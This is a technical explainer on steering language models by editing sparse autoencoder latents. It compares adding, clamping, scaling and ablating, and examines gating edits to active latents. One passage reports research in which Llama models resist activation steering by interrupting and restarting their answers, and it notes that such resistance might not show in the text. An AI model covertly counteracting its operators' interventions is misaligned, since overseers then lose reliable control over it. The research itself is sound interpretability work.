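# Editing Sparse Autoencoder Latents: Intervening Only Where They Are Active

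## What a sparse autoencoder latent is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an internal activation of a larger network as a short list of active components, called latents. Researchers have mostly used SAEs to inspect language models. For example, a researcher finds a latent that is active on legal text and takes this as a sign that the model represents something about law at that point. Researchers can also use latents to change the model while it runs. They raise or lower a latent's value and put the altered activation back, and the model continues from there with its weights unchanged. There are several methods for doing this, and many change a latent only where it is already active. Whether that restriction makes sense depends on what a latent is a coordinate of.

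### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the report on a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. A single layer usually contributes only a small fraction of the total, so even a large error in its output is a small error in the stream, while a large error in the stream itself makes the model's predictions much worse. Most steering methods act on the stream, presumably because a change there reaches everything downstream.

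The individual coordinates of the vector mean little on their own, because a coordinate or neuron that responds to one concept tends to respond to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. This is possible if each concept has a direction instead of a coordinate. An n-dimensional space can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Their slight overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present on any one token. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests that the activation for the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for concepts such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

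The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call it somewhat contested, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues in which models represent some concepts as circles. An SAE is built on this assumption, so structure that doesn't fit it tends to be spread over several latents or left out of the SAE's description.

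### The encoder, the decoder and the error

For an activation x with n coordinates, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and leaves a remainder

e = x − x̂.

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent, its pre-activation. The function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The result is the code z, a list of M non-negative values, with M much larger than n. A latent is one entry of this list, and it is active on a token if its value for that token is above zero. The decoder turns z into x̂, an approximation of the original activation x, and e is the reconstruction error.

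Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector which that latent contributes per unit of its value. With d_1 to d_M for these columns, the three lines combine into

x = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_M d_M + e.

This equation holds exactly for every activation, even if the SAE is poor, because e is defined as whatever the sum misses. All the edits in the later sections change the right-hand side, and some of them drop e, which alters the model's output even if no latent is edited. In Gemma Scope and its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), every decoder direction has length one. A latent with the value 5 therefore adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction, and values are comparable between latents of the same SAE.

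A latent's encoder direction, which activates it, generally differs from its decoder direction, which it contributes to the autoencoder's output. In both Gemma Scope releases, the encoder starts training as a copy of the decoder, but their weights are not tied afterwards. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector whose weights must also cancel out anything that might interfere with detection, and they take the decoder direction as the representation of the concept. Edits likewise use the encoder's output to tell whether a latent is active, and add or remove the decoder direction.

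Training needs no labels and minimises the squared length of e, usually together with a penalty for using too many latents. A latent gets its name only later, when someone (or another language model) summarises what the texts on which it is active have in common. In many papers, "feature" means both the latent and the concept it supposedly captures. Lieberum and colleagues use separate terms, with good reason, because whether a latent matches a concept has to be tested.

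### Three rules for setting latents to zero

Everything about "active" and "inactive" hangs on the function σ. Three versions are in common use.

The oldest is ReLU, which replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones alone. This alone does not produce a sparse code, so ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of all latent values (an L1 penalty). The penalty also shrinks every value, including those of latents that should be strongly active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains the problem with a toy case. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is high when its concept is present, and low but sometimes still positive when the concept is absent. ReLU lets those small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias b_enc removes them, but it also lowers every genuine value by the same amount.

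Their remedy, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. Training now penalizes the number of active latents rather than how strongly they activate. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and often slightly better.

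TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets all others to zero. Because k is fixed in advance, training needs no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied this older method to large language models and used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

An invented example with five latents shows how far the rules can diverge on the same input.

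| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 (1.0) |
| B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 (1.6) |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 (0.5) |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 (0.5) |
| E | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.5) |

Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether latent B is active depends only on B's own pre-activation, but under TopK it also depends on the other latents' pre-activations. If C's pre-activation rose to 1.5, B would drop to zero even if its own pre-activation stayed the same. The rule "edit this latent only if it is active" is therefore a somewhat different condition for a TopK SAE than for a JumpReLU one, even when both have learned much the same direction. BatchTopK, a compromise that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, picks the largest values across a whole batch of tokens during training and uses a single threshold for all latents after training.

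### Widths and L0 values

An SAE's width is the number of latents it has. Its L0 is the number active on a token, which papers usually report as an average over tokens. TopK fixes L0 at k for every token, while with JumpReLU it varies from token to token.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million and several levels of sparsity at each width. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an average L0 close to 100 for the "canonical" versions it uses. The newer SAEs of McDougall and colleagues, for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, cover the same range of widths, with L0 targets between 10 and 150. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with widths from 32,000 to 128,000 and a k of 50 or 100. Users seem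 to settle near the lower of these values. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for example, uses 50 on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The residual stream of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and its SAE has 65,536 latents. At k = 50, fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on any token.

Some of that width is unusable because some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die this way without countermeasures, and 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE with them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that some latents (fewer than 0.06% in an SAE of width 131,000) were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. An edit restricted to active latents would therefore have no effect on dead latents, but it could change each of these frequent latents on more than a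 tenth of tokens.

These L0 values may also be wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a given activation has a correct L0, roughly the number of concepts present, and that an SAE with too few active latents lowers its error by blending correlated concepts into each latent. Most of the literature instead treats L0 as a tradeoff between a simpler description and a more accurate one. In their toy model with 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents learned blended directions and reached a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the true directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88, so training favors the blended directions over the true ones. Negatively correlated concepts are blended in too, so a latent for French poetry could include a small negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

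No one knows the true concepts in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used proxies. They measured how much decoder directions overlap and how well small sets of latents did on more than 100 classification tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250, while most open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. They say their overlap measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one.

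If they are right, changing a single latent affects several concepts at once, sometimes in combinations that never occur in ordinary text. They suspect this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they ran no steering experiment to check. Jørgensen and Hansen did run steering experiments, and found signs that both low-L0 and high-L0 SAEs from Gemma Scope can work. That counts against the view that steering needs a very sparse SAE, but it does little to support or undermine the blending explanation.

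### Dense steering vectors, and what "sparse" refers to

The main alternative to editing latents needs no SAE. One collects prompts that show some property and prompts that do not, for example polite and rude replies, records the residual stream at a chosen layer for both sets, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean of x over the prompts with the property − mean of x over the prompts without it.

During generation, one then replaces x with x + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength. The vector v is a dense steering vector, and the method is often called DiffMean. It takes little compute and is hard to beat. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, report that DiffMean consistently outperformed more complex methods in a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues on controlling a model's output language.

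In their own method, Wong and colleagues build the vector from latents that are active on text in the target language but not on random strings of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, typically fewer than five latents per language meet this criterion. They multiply each latent's average value by its decoder direction, add up the results and scale the sum to length one. They then multiply this vector by a coefficient and add it to the residual stream, much as one would with v.

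The residual stream is a dense vector both before and after any edit, and this applies to every method in the sections that follow. A decoder direction has non-zero entries in practically all coordinates, so in Qwen3-8B adding even a small multiple of one changes practically all 4,096 numbers. The description of the activation in latents, however, can be sparse. Changing one latent in that description changes one entry in a list of 65,536, and the other active entries keep their values. This is true of the list as the editor wrote it, but passing the edited activation through the encoder again need not produce the same list.

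### What an edit has to settle

Two demonstrations in *Qwen-Scope* show that suppressing a latent and strengthening one place different requirements on an edit. In the first, a Qwen3 model received an English prompt and drifted into Chinese. The researchers ranked the latents by their values on the faulty response, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. In the second, a model was continuing a story in modern Chinese, and strengthening a latent for classical Chinese moved it into a literary register. That latent was presumably weak or inactive on the modern story, so an edit applied only where it was active might never have taken effect. Both demonstrations are single cases without error rates.

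To make such an edit, one must first pick a latent, usually by comparing average latent values between texts with and without the property. This is the DiffMean recipe applied to z instead of x. A latent that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents search SAEs of 131,072 latents each in Gemma 2 9B for the best match to each of 20 concepts. The best agent's choices scored 92.91 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from lookalikes, against 98.92 for latents that human experts had picked. The latents were also scored on steering, measured by how much more of the concept appears in the output than with no edit or with a random direction of equal length, whichever is higher. The best agent reached 31.47 and the experts' latents 57.75. Some of the expert latents came from public steering presets,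 so part of the gap between the agent's and experts' scores may reflect how those were chosen. But the experts' latents also scored much lower on steering than on detection, which suggests that the two are separate abilities of a latent.

Editing a latent also requires choosing the size of the change and which tokens to edit. Jørgensen and Hansen set latents to values between 100 and 575, choosing each latent's value separately because they did not expect one strength to suit all of them. They edited every token, including the start-of-text marker, so they did not use the information about where the latent was active. It is also unknown what else an edit will change, since decoder directions overlap and later layers respond to the whole vector. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, some of the latents that the agents picked made the generated text worse when the evaluators steered with them.

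## Four ways to edit a latent, and what each adds to the residual stream

Once someone has picked a latent, the edit is a rule that replaces its value z_i with a new value z'_i. Most published edits follow one of four rules:

- adding: z'_i = z_i + a
- clamping: z'_i = c
- scaling: z'_i = s · z_i
- ablating: z'_i = 0

The editor picks the numbers a, c and s. Ablating is the same as clamping to zero or scaling by zero, but is common enough to have its own name. The new value still depends on how active the latent was after adding or scaling by a nonzero number, but not after clamping or ablating.

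Papers name these rules inconsistently. Jørgensen and Hansen use "feature steering" for clamping, while Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses it for adding. A reported result about "steering with an SAE" can therefore refer to either, and the two can have opposite effects on the same token.

### From the edited code to the residual stream

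The most literal way to carry out an edit is to run the SAE on the activation, change one entry of the code, decode the changed code and add the original reconstruction error back. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp latents in this way, and they take the procedure from Anthropic's work of 2024. The result is

x' = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + … + z'_i d_i + … + z_M d_M + e.

The original activation x is the same sum with z_i in place of z'_i. If we subtract one from the other, the bias, the error and all the other latents cancel, which leaves

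x' = x + (z'_i − z_i) d_i.

So an error-preserving edit is itself a vector addition. It moves the activation along the latent's decoder direction, by the difference between the new value and the old one. Substituting the four rules gives

- adding: x' = x + a d_i
- clamping: x' = x + (c − z_i) d_i
- scaling: x' = x + (s − 1) z_i d_i
- ablating: x' = x − z_i d_i

If an edit changes several latents of the same SAE, their terms add. The derivation assumes that we add the reconstruction error e back; otherwise, the activation also shifts by −e.

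The formula for adding does not contain z_i. It is the fixed steering of the previous section, x + αv, with a decoder direction as v, so the SAE is no longer needed once that direction has been chosen. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) had only a layer 50 SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, but they added its decoder directions at layer 33, where steering gave better results. Clamping at layer 33 would have required running the encoder on activations from a layer it was not trained on.

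The other three formulas contain z_i, so the size of the change depends on the token. But the activation always moves forwards or backwards along d_i, so these edits differ less from fixed steering than the use of an SAE might suggest.

Clamping a latent to c gives x − z_i d_i + c d_i, which is the same as ablating the latent and then adding c times its decoder direction. On a token where the latent is inactive, z_i is zero, so clamping to c and adding c d_i are the same operation. Since few latents are active on any one token, clamping a randomly picked latent on every token is almost the same as adding a fixed vector. The two can differ more in practice, because people rarely pick latents at random, and a latent that was inactive on the prompt may well become active once the model starts writing about the concept.

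### The same latent on four tokens

Suppose the decoder direction has length one, and the latent is 0, 2, 6 and 10 on four tokens. The table shows how far each edit moves the activation along that direction.

| Value before the edit | Add 4 | Clamp to 8 | Double | Ablate | Clamp to 8 only if active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +4 | +6 | +2 | −2 | +6 |
| 6 | +4 | +2 | +6 | −6 | +2 |
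| 10 | +4 | −2 | +10 | −10 | −2 |

Doubling or ablating a latent does not change the first token, because the change is proportional to the latent's value, which is zero there. These edits therefore need no gate to restrict them to active latents. Scaling also cannot introduce a concept that the text does not already contain, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

Adding and plain clamping both change the first token. Plain clamping changes it more than any other token because the latent starts at zero there, farthest from the target of 8. If the latent represents a topic that comes up once in a long document, plain clamping makes its largest change on nearly every token. The gate in the last column sets the first token's entry to zero and leaves the others as they were. People usually use it to keep unrelated text unchanged.

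The gate also makes the edit more abrupt. Suppose this latent belongs to a JumpReLU SAE and has a threshold of 1. At a pre-activation of 0.99 the latent is inactive, so the gated clamp does nothing. At 1.01 it is active, and the clamp changes the activation by 6.99. Without the gate, the clamp would change the activation by 8 in the first case and 6.99 in the second. With the gate, one token can therefore get almost the largest possible change while another with nearly the same pre-activation gets none.

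As the last row shows, clamping a latent to 8 weakens the concept on a token where the latent is already at 10, though the goal is usually to strengthen it. The gate doesn't prevent this, because the latent is active there. One remedy is to clamp only from below, z'_i = max(z_i, c), which would change the latent by +8, +6, +2 and 0 on the four tokens. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) call this minimum clamping in *AXBENCH* and tested it alongside ordinary clamping.

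Duan avoids clamping because of this reversal of sign. He tests whether steering with a latent pushes the model's output in a consistent direction across contexts. For each of 300 latents in each of four models, he mixes contexts where the latent is most active with random ones and ones where it is weak or inactive. For small edits, the effect on later layers is roughly proportional to the distance moved along d_i, so a negative change has roughly the opposite effect of a positive one. Clamping would have produced both positive and negative changes in the same test, so even a latent with a perfectly consistent effect might have looked erratic. Duan therefore adds the decoder direction with a coefficient of 1.0 in every context.

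A clamp will regularly weaken a latent if c is in the middle of the latent's usual range. It will practically never do so on ordinary text if c is several times the highest value ever recorded for the latent.

### How researchers set the strength

The effect of a value such as 8 depends on the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents in Gemma 2 9B to values in the hundreds, but in the Llama experiment described below, 20 was far too high. Researchers therefore express the strength relative to a reference value, most often the latent's maximum activation on a large sample of text.

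Anthropic's early experiments used this yardstick. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and clamped individual latents to about five to ten times their maximum while the model generated text. They added the reconstruction error back. Also in May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge clamped in one of the model's middle layers. The model turned its answers towards the bridge or spoke as if it were the bridge. Anthropic took the demonstration down after 24 hours, but it made clamping the best-known way of steering with an SAE.

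A later Anthropic study, which covered social biases among other topics, described a "sweet spot" of steering factors between −5 and 5 in which the model's capabilities did not change significantly. Ablation sets a latent to zero, while a negative factor clamps it below zero. This pushes the activation backwards along the decoder direction on every token, including those where the latent was inactive.

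Wu and colleagues also multiply a factor by the latent's maximum activation. This makes edit strengths comparable between a latent that rarely exceeds 2 and one that often reaches 50, but it doesn't account for the length of the residual stream vector being edited.

*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, applied Anthropic's range of five to ten times a latent's maximum activation to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The experiment used a latent in layer 15 that was active on texts about the Eiffel Tower. Its recorded maximum was 4.77, which put the range at roughly 24 to 48, but strengths above 20 almost always made the model produce repetitive gibberish.

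A likely reason is that the added vector is longer than the activation itself. In this model, an activation's length roughly equals its layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. If the decoder direction is roughly perpendicular to the activation, adding a vector of length 24 turns the activation by about 58 degrees, and adding one of length 48 turns it by about 73 degrees. In both cases, later layers receive a vector that points mostly in the Eiffel Tower direction.

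A search over 50 prompts found that the best strength was about half the activation's length, or very roughly twice the latent's maximum. If the added direction is perpendicular to the activation, this turns the activation by about 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer. It is unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated much higher multiples. Its activations may have been longer relative to its latents' maximum values, in which case the same multiple would have been a smaller relative change.

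Even with the better measure, the usable range of strengths was narrow and depended on the prompt. When the prompt was "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

A third approach calibrates each latent's strength by its effect on the model's output. McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards topics unrelated to the question and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. For each latent, they searched for the strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored 30 on average. When they instead gave all latents the same strength, some produced gibberish and others had too little effect. They were studying how often a model abandons an off-topic answer and starts again, which happened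 in 7.4% of responses with calibration and at most 2.7% with a uniform strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for every latent and generated 20 responses with each, or 400 responses per latent. They chose the strength using some of the responses and scored it on the rest, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result. This is practical for a few dozen latents, but not for all the latents in an SAE that has 131,000.

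### Whether clamping works better than adding

Only adding and clamping can introduce a concept when its latent is inactive, so anyone who wants to strengthen a latent has to choose between them. Both Wu and colleagues and *The Eiffel Tower Llama* compared the two directly, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Both used nearly the same scoring. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether the concept appears, whether the response follows the user's instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The response's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The final result is the average score over all responses, between 0 and 2.

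Wu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. On average, adding scored 0.165, clamping 0.088 and minimum clamping 0.090, all far below the score of around 0.9 for a plain instruction in the prompt. A response scores at least 1 unless it fails completely on some criterion and is rated zero, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six avoided a zero. With clamping, at most about one in eleven did.

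*The Eiffel Tower Llama* first tested adding on 400 prompts, using the best strength from its search. The average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and the combined score was 0.44. The unsteered model scored 1.67 when prompted to mention the tower. Clamping the same latent at the same strength increased the concept rating and the number of responses containing "Eiffel" without harming the other two ratings, so the project used clamping from then on. The comparison covers only one hand-picked latent in one model, and the score is very noisy.

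Apart from the choice of rule, a lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words made the text more fluent without weakening the concept. The search had found 19 latents for the Eiffel Tower in different layers, and an automatic procedure tuned the strengths for two of them and then for eight. Both versions were only marginally better than editing a single latent. Fluency and instruction following rose a little, while the concept rating fell slightly. The latents were probably redundant, so editing several of them amounted to spreading the same edit over several layers. The noise may also have kept the procedure from finding the best strengths.

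*The Eiffel Tower Llama* offers two explanations for why clamping might help. One is that adding overshoots when the latent is already active, as it is after the model has mentioned the tower. The other is that latents that suppress the concept counteract the steering, and that clamping overrides them by holding the steered latent at a fixed level.

The formulas favor the first explanation. Since z_i is never negative, clamping to c adds at most c to the activation, which is never more than adding c does. The two edits are identical where the latent is inactive, so any advantage of clamping must start on tokens where the latent was already active and clamping added less. With a strength of 8, adding takes a latent from 4.77 to nearly 13, whereas clamping sets it to 8, and a strength of 11 was enough to ruin the answer to one of the prompts. Suppression can at most bring the latent down to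 zero, where clamping is no stronger than adding. This holds for a clamp that uses the latent's value from the encoder, as in the formulas above.

There is independent evidence that models can resist steering. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right", and then gave a better answer in 3.8% of steered responses. When they ablated 26 latents that seemed to be involved, the share of responses in which the model started again fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random latents produced no such reduction. But in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model used in the Eiffel Tower experiment, fewer than 1% of responses contained a successful correction. This measure counts only corrections that the model puts into words, so the model could still resist steering in ways that its text doesn't show.

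On Gemma, the extra push from adding seems to have helped, so those results need a different explanation. Ordinary and minimum clamping differ only on tokens where the latent already exceeds the target, and their scores are almost the same, so weakening strong latents doesn't explain why clamping did badly. That leaves the tokens where the latent was active but below the target, where adding takes it past the target and both clamps stop at it.

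The two results may differ because the best rule depends on how strong the edit already is. The extra amount from adding would bring out the concept when the edit is too weak, but make the text worse when the edit is already close to making it incoherent, as it was in the Eiffel Tower experiment. Testing this would require comparing both rules on the same latents over a full range of strengths. Neither comparison did this, and the Eiffel Tower experiment tuned the strength for adding and reused it for clamping.

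The low scores on Gemma also do not show that clamping fails on those models. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. With latents selected using labelled data, and a separate strength for each, they came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. They tested only clamping, so their result cannot settle whether adding or clamping is better, but it does suggest that the choice of latent and strength matters more.

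## Restricting the edit to active latents, and what stays sparse

The four rules set a latent's new value. A gate determines the tokens on which the latent gets that value, usually by whether it is already active there:

z'_i = r(z_i) if z_i > t, and z'_i = z_i otherwise.

Here r is any of the four rules and t is a threshold, usually zero. If the latent is inactive, z'_i − z_i is zero, so an error-preserving edit leaves the activation unchanged. Unlearning experiments, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model, combine this gate with a negative clamp.

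Many steering methods have no gate, including the plain addition that *Qwen-Scope* describes as a common way to steer with latents. Scaling doesn't need a gate because it leaves inactive latents at zero. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses error-preserving scaling to weaken or strengthen chosen latents in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

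### Unrelated text, and the cases the encoder misses

Gating can prevent an edit from affecting unrelated text. If the latent is inactive on every token of a conversation, the gated edit changes none of the activations, and the model computes exactly what it would have without the edit. An ungated addition changes the activations on every token, even when its coefficient is small.

The benefit of restricting the edit depends on how well the encoder classifies tokens. If the latent is active on an unrelated token, that token gets the full edit. Raising the threshold t removes the weakest of these false positives, but the edit then skips more relevant tokens. Even at t = 0, some latents are inactive in many relevant cases.

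Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and had a language model write 10 similar passages. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. They did not give the language model a description of the latent, because a poor description could have produced off-topic passages.

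Most latents scored well on sensitivity. But in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents that scored highest on interpretability had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Reading such a latent's top examples would not reveal the problem. To check that the new passages were on topic, Tian and colleagues showed human raters 62 that had failed to activate their latent. The raters found 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

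Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the wider SAEs missed about twice as many cases. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 missed fewer. One known cause of misses is absorption. If an SAE has latents for both "math" and "algebra", the sparsity penalty favors leaving "math" inactive on algebra texts, because the "algebra" latent can already represent that they are about math. An edit gated on "math" would then skip those texts.

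The true miss rates are probably higher. Tian and colleagues dropped latents that were too rare to yield 15 passages, and latents that often stopped activating when a passage was cut short. In the widest SAEs these filters removed 79% of the latents, leaving the common and simple ones. Sensitivity is also scored per passage, while a gate works per token, so a passage can count as a success and still contain relevant tokens that the edit would skip.

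Missing a token matters most when the aim is to suppress a concept, because the concept survives there. Ablation has the same weakness, since it has no effect where the latent is inactive. Subtracting a fixed vector from every token doesn't depend on the encoder, but it also changes unrelated text. A compromise is to open the gate when any of several related latents is active, such as "math" or "algebra". The gate can also use something other than the SAE's own values. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds a single direction from the latents whose average value rises most on text with the target behaviour, and combines per-token gating of that direction with a separate behavioural probe.

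A gated edit, which changes a latent only where it is active, also affects fewer tokens than an ungated one. If the gated edit does less damage, that may be because it targets the right tokens or just because it changes fewer of them. A fair test would include a control that edits the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

The gate has a more basic limitation for strengthening, because an edit that needs an active latent may never take effect if the concept is absent from the text so far, as with the latent for classical Chinese in *Qwen-Scope*.

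### Whether active latents make a more natural combination

Another argument for the gate is that some latents regularly occur together while others almost never do. The model's later layers have only ever received the combinations that text produces. An ungated clamp can activate a tax-law latent in the middle of a recipe, whereas a gated edit changes only latents that the text has already activated.

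The best evidence that combinations matter comes from GPT-2 small. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of latents and tested whether the model responded to them as it does to real ones. They relied on an earlier finding that moving a real early-layer activation step by step towards another activation changes the final layer little at first and then abruptly. The abrupt change comes sooner when the target is another real activation than when it is a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

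They constructed the artificial targets in three ways, each starting from the list of latents active on a real token:

- Replace every active latent with a randomly chosen one.
- Replace each with a latent that is active about equally often on ordinary text.
- Do the same for the strongest latent, then choose the others so that their decoder directions have the same cosines with it as in the real activation.

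In all three methods, each new latent took the value of the one it replaced. The researchers then moved the activation towards the target in 100 steps of length 0.5 and noted the step at which the final layer changed fastest. They did this 1,000 times for each kind of target.

| Target of the movement | Average step of fastest change | Distance from the results for real targets (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
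| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Latents matched for frequency and cosine | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Latents matched for frequency only | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Fully random latents did worse than latents matched for frequency. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relations between latents matter, so a real activation is not just a "bag of SAE latents". Cosine matching did better partly because its targets lay closer to the starting point. When the researchers set the step size relative to that distance, the gap between the two matched methods narrowed.

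Because the values came from a real activation in every case, the differences must come from the choice of latents. That supports the gate, which edits a latent only where the text already activates it. But the experiment replaced all the active latents at once, while a typical edit changes one. It also used ten-token prompts and activations from the second of GPT-2's 12 layers, whereas most steering is done in the middle layers of large models.

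A gated edit can still produce an unnatural activation. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the relative values of the latents also matter, and a gated clamp to ten times a latent's maximum changes these even though the same latents stay active. Ablation can break up a combination of latents by removing one of them. Giglemiani and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which ablating a latent harmed the model considerably more than doubling it did, although both move the activation by the same distance.

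Even the best artificial activations had less pronounced plateaus than real ones. A plateau is a region around an activation where small disturbances have little effect on the final layer. The plateaus around activations matched only for frequency were the steepest. If edited activations also lose their plateaus, other small disturbances would have larger effects after an edit than before it. The experiment did not edit real activations, so this remains a guess.

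### Three meanings of "preserving sparsity"

Researchers often say that an edit preserves sparsity, and they can mean any of these:

- The edited code has no more non-zero latents than the original code.
- Every value in the edited code is one that the SAE could have produced. No value is negative, a JumpReLU latent is either at zero or above its threshold, and a TopK code has at most k non-zero values.
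- The encoder returns a sparse code when it runs on the edited activation.

The number of latents and the range of values describe the list the editor wrote, while re-encoding tests the activation the model receives.

Clamping a latent to a positive value without gating adds one non-zero entry to the code wherever that latent was inactive. With a JumpReLU SAE, the new value is within the allowed range if it exceeds the latent's threshold. With a TopK SAE, the edited code has k + 1 non-zero values, which the encoder cannot produce.

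A gated clamp to a negative value, say −20, leaves the number of non-zero latents unchanged, because the gate allows edits only to latents that were already non-zero. But no SAE with one of the three σ functions can produce −20. This is a limit of the SAE, not the model, since a residual stream vector can point backwards along a decoder direction. Still, the SAE's training provides no example of what a negative value stands for.

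What re-encoding returns depends on how far the edit moves the activation. Write w_j for latent j's encoder weights. If an error-preserving edit changes latent i from z_i to z'_i, the pre-activation of any latent j changes by

(z'_i − z_i) (w_j · d_i).

Editing one entry of the code can change two entries when the edited activation is re-encoded. For example, suppose two latents have decoder directions of length one with a cosine of 0.3, encoder weights equal to those directions, and thresholds of 1. Adding 8 along the first direction raises the second latent's pre-activation by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which activates the second latent if its pre-activation was between −1.4 and 1. A pre-activation of −0.5 rises to 1.9, so the latent becomes active, but one of −2 rises only to 0.4, so the latent stays inactive.

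The gate does not prevent this on tokens where it opens. Clamping the first latent from 2 to 10 also moves the activation by 8 and raises its neighbour by 2.4. The re-encoded code is certain to be the same only where the gate stays closed, because the activation hasn't changed there. Lowering a latent has similar side effects. If the first latent is at 6 and a gated clamp sets it to −20, the activation moves by −26. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 loses 7.8 and may become inactive, while one with a cosine of −0.2 gains 5.2 and may become active.

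In a real SAE, the encoder weights differ from the decoder directions and cancel some of this interference. If they cancelled all of it, w_j · d_i would be zero, and an edit of any size would leave the neighbour unchanged. Any remaining interference grows in proportion to the edit.

A rough calculation suggests how quickly the number of newly active latents can grow with the strength of the edit. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 latents whose encoder weights are random relative to the edited direction, all of them 5 below their thresholds. An edit of length 8 could activate only latents with a cosine above 0.6, and none would reach that by chance. An edit of length 100 needs a cosine of just 0.05, which about 45 latents would have, roughly as many as are active on an ordinary token.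 Real latents are neither random nor all equally far from their thresholds, so the exact number means little, but an edit that activates few extra latents at one strength can fill the re-encoded code with them at a higher one.

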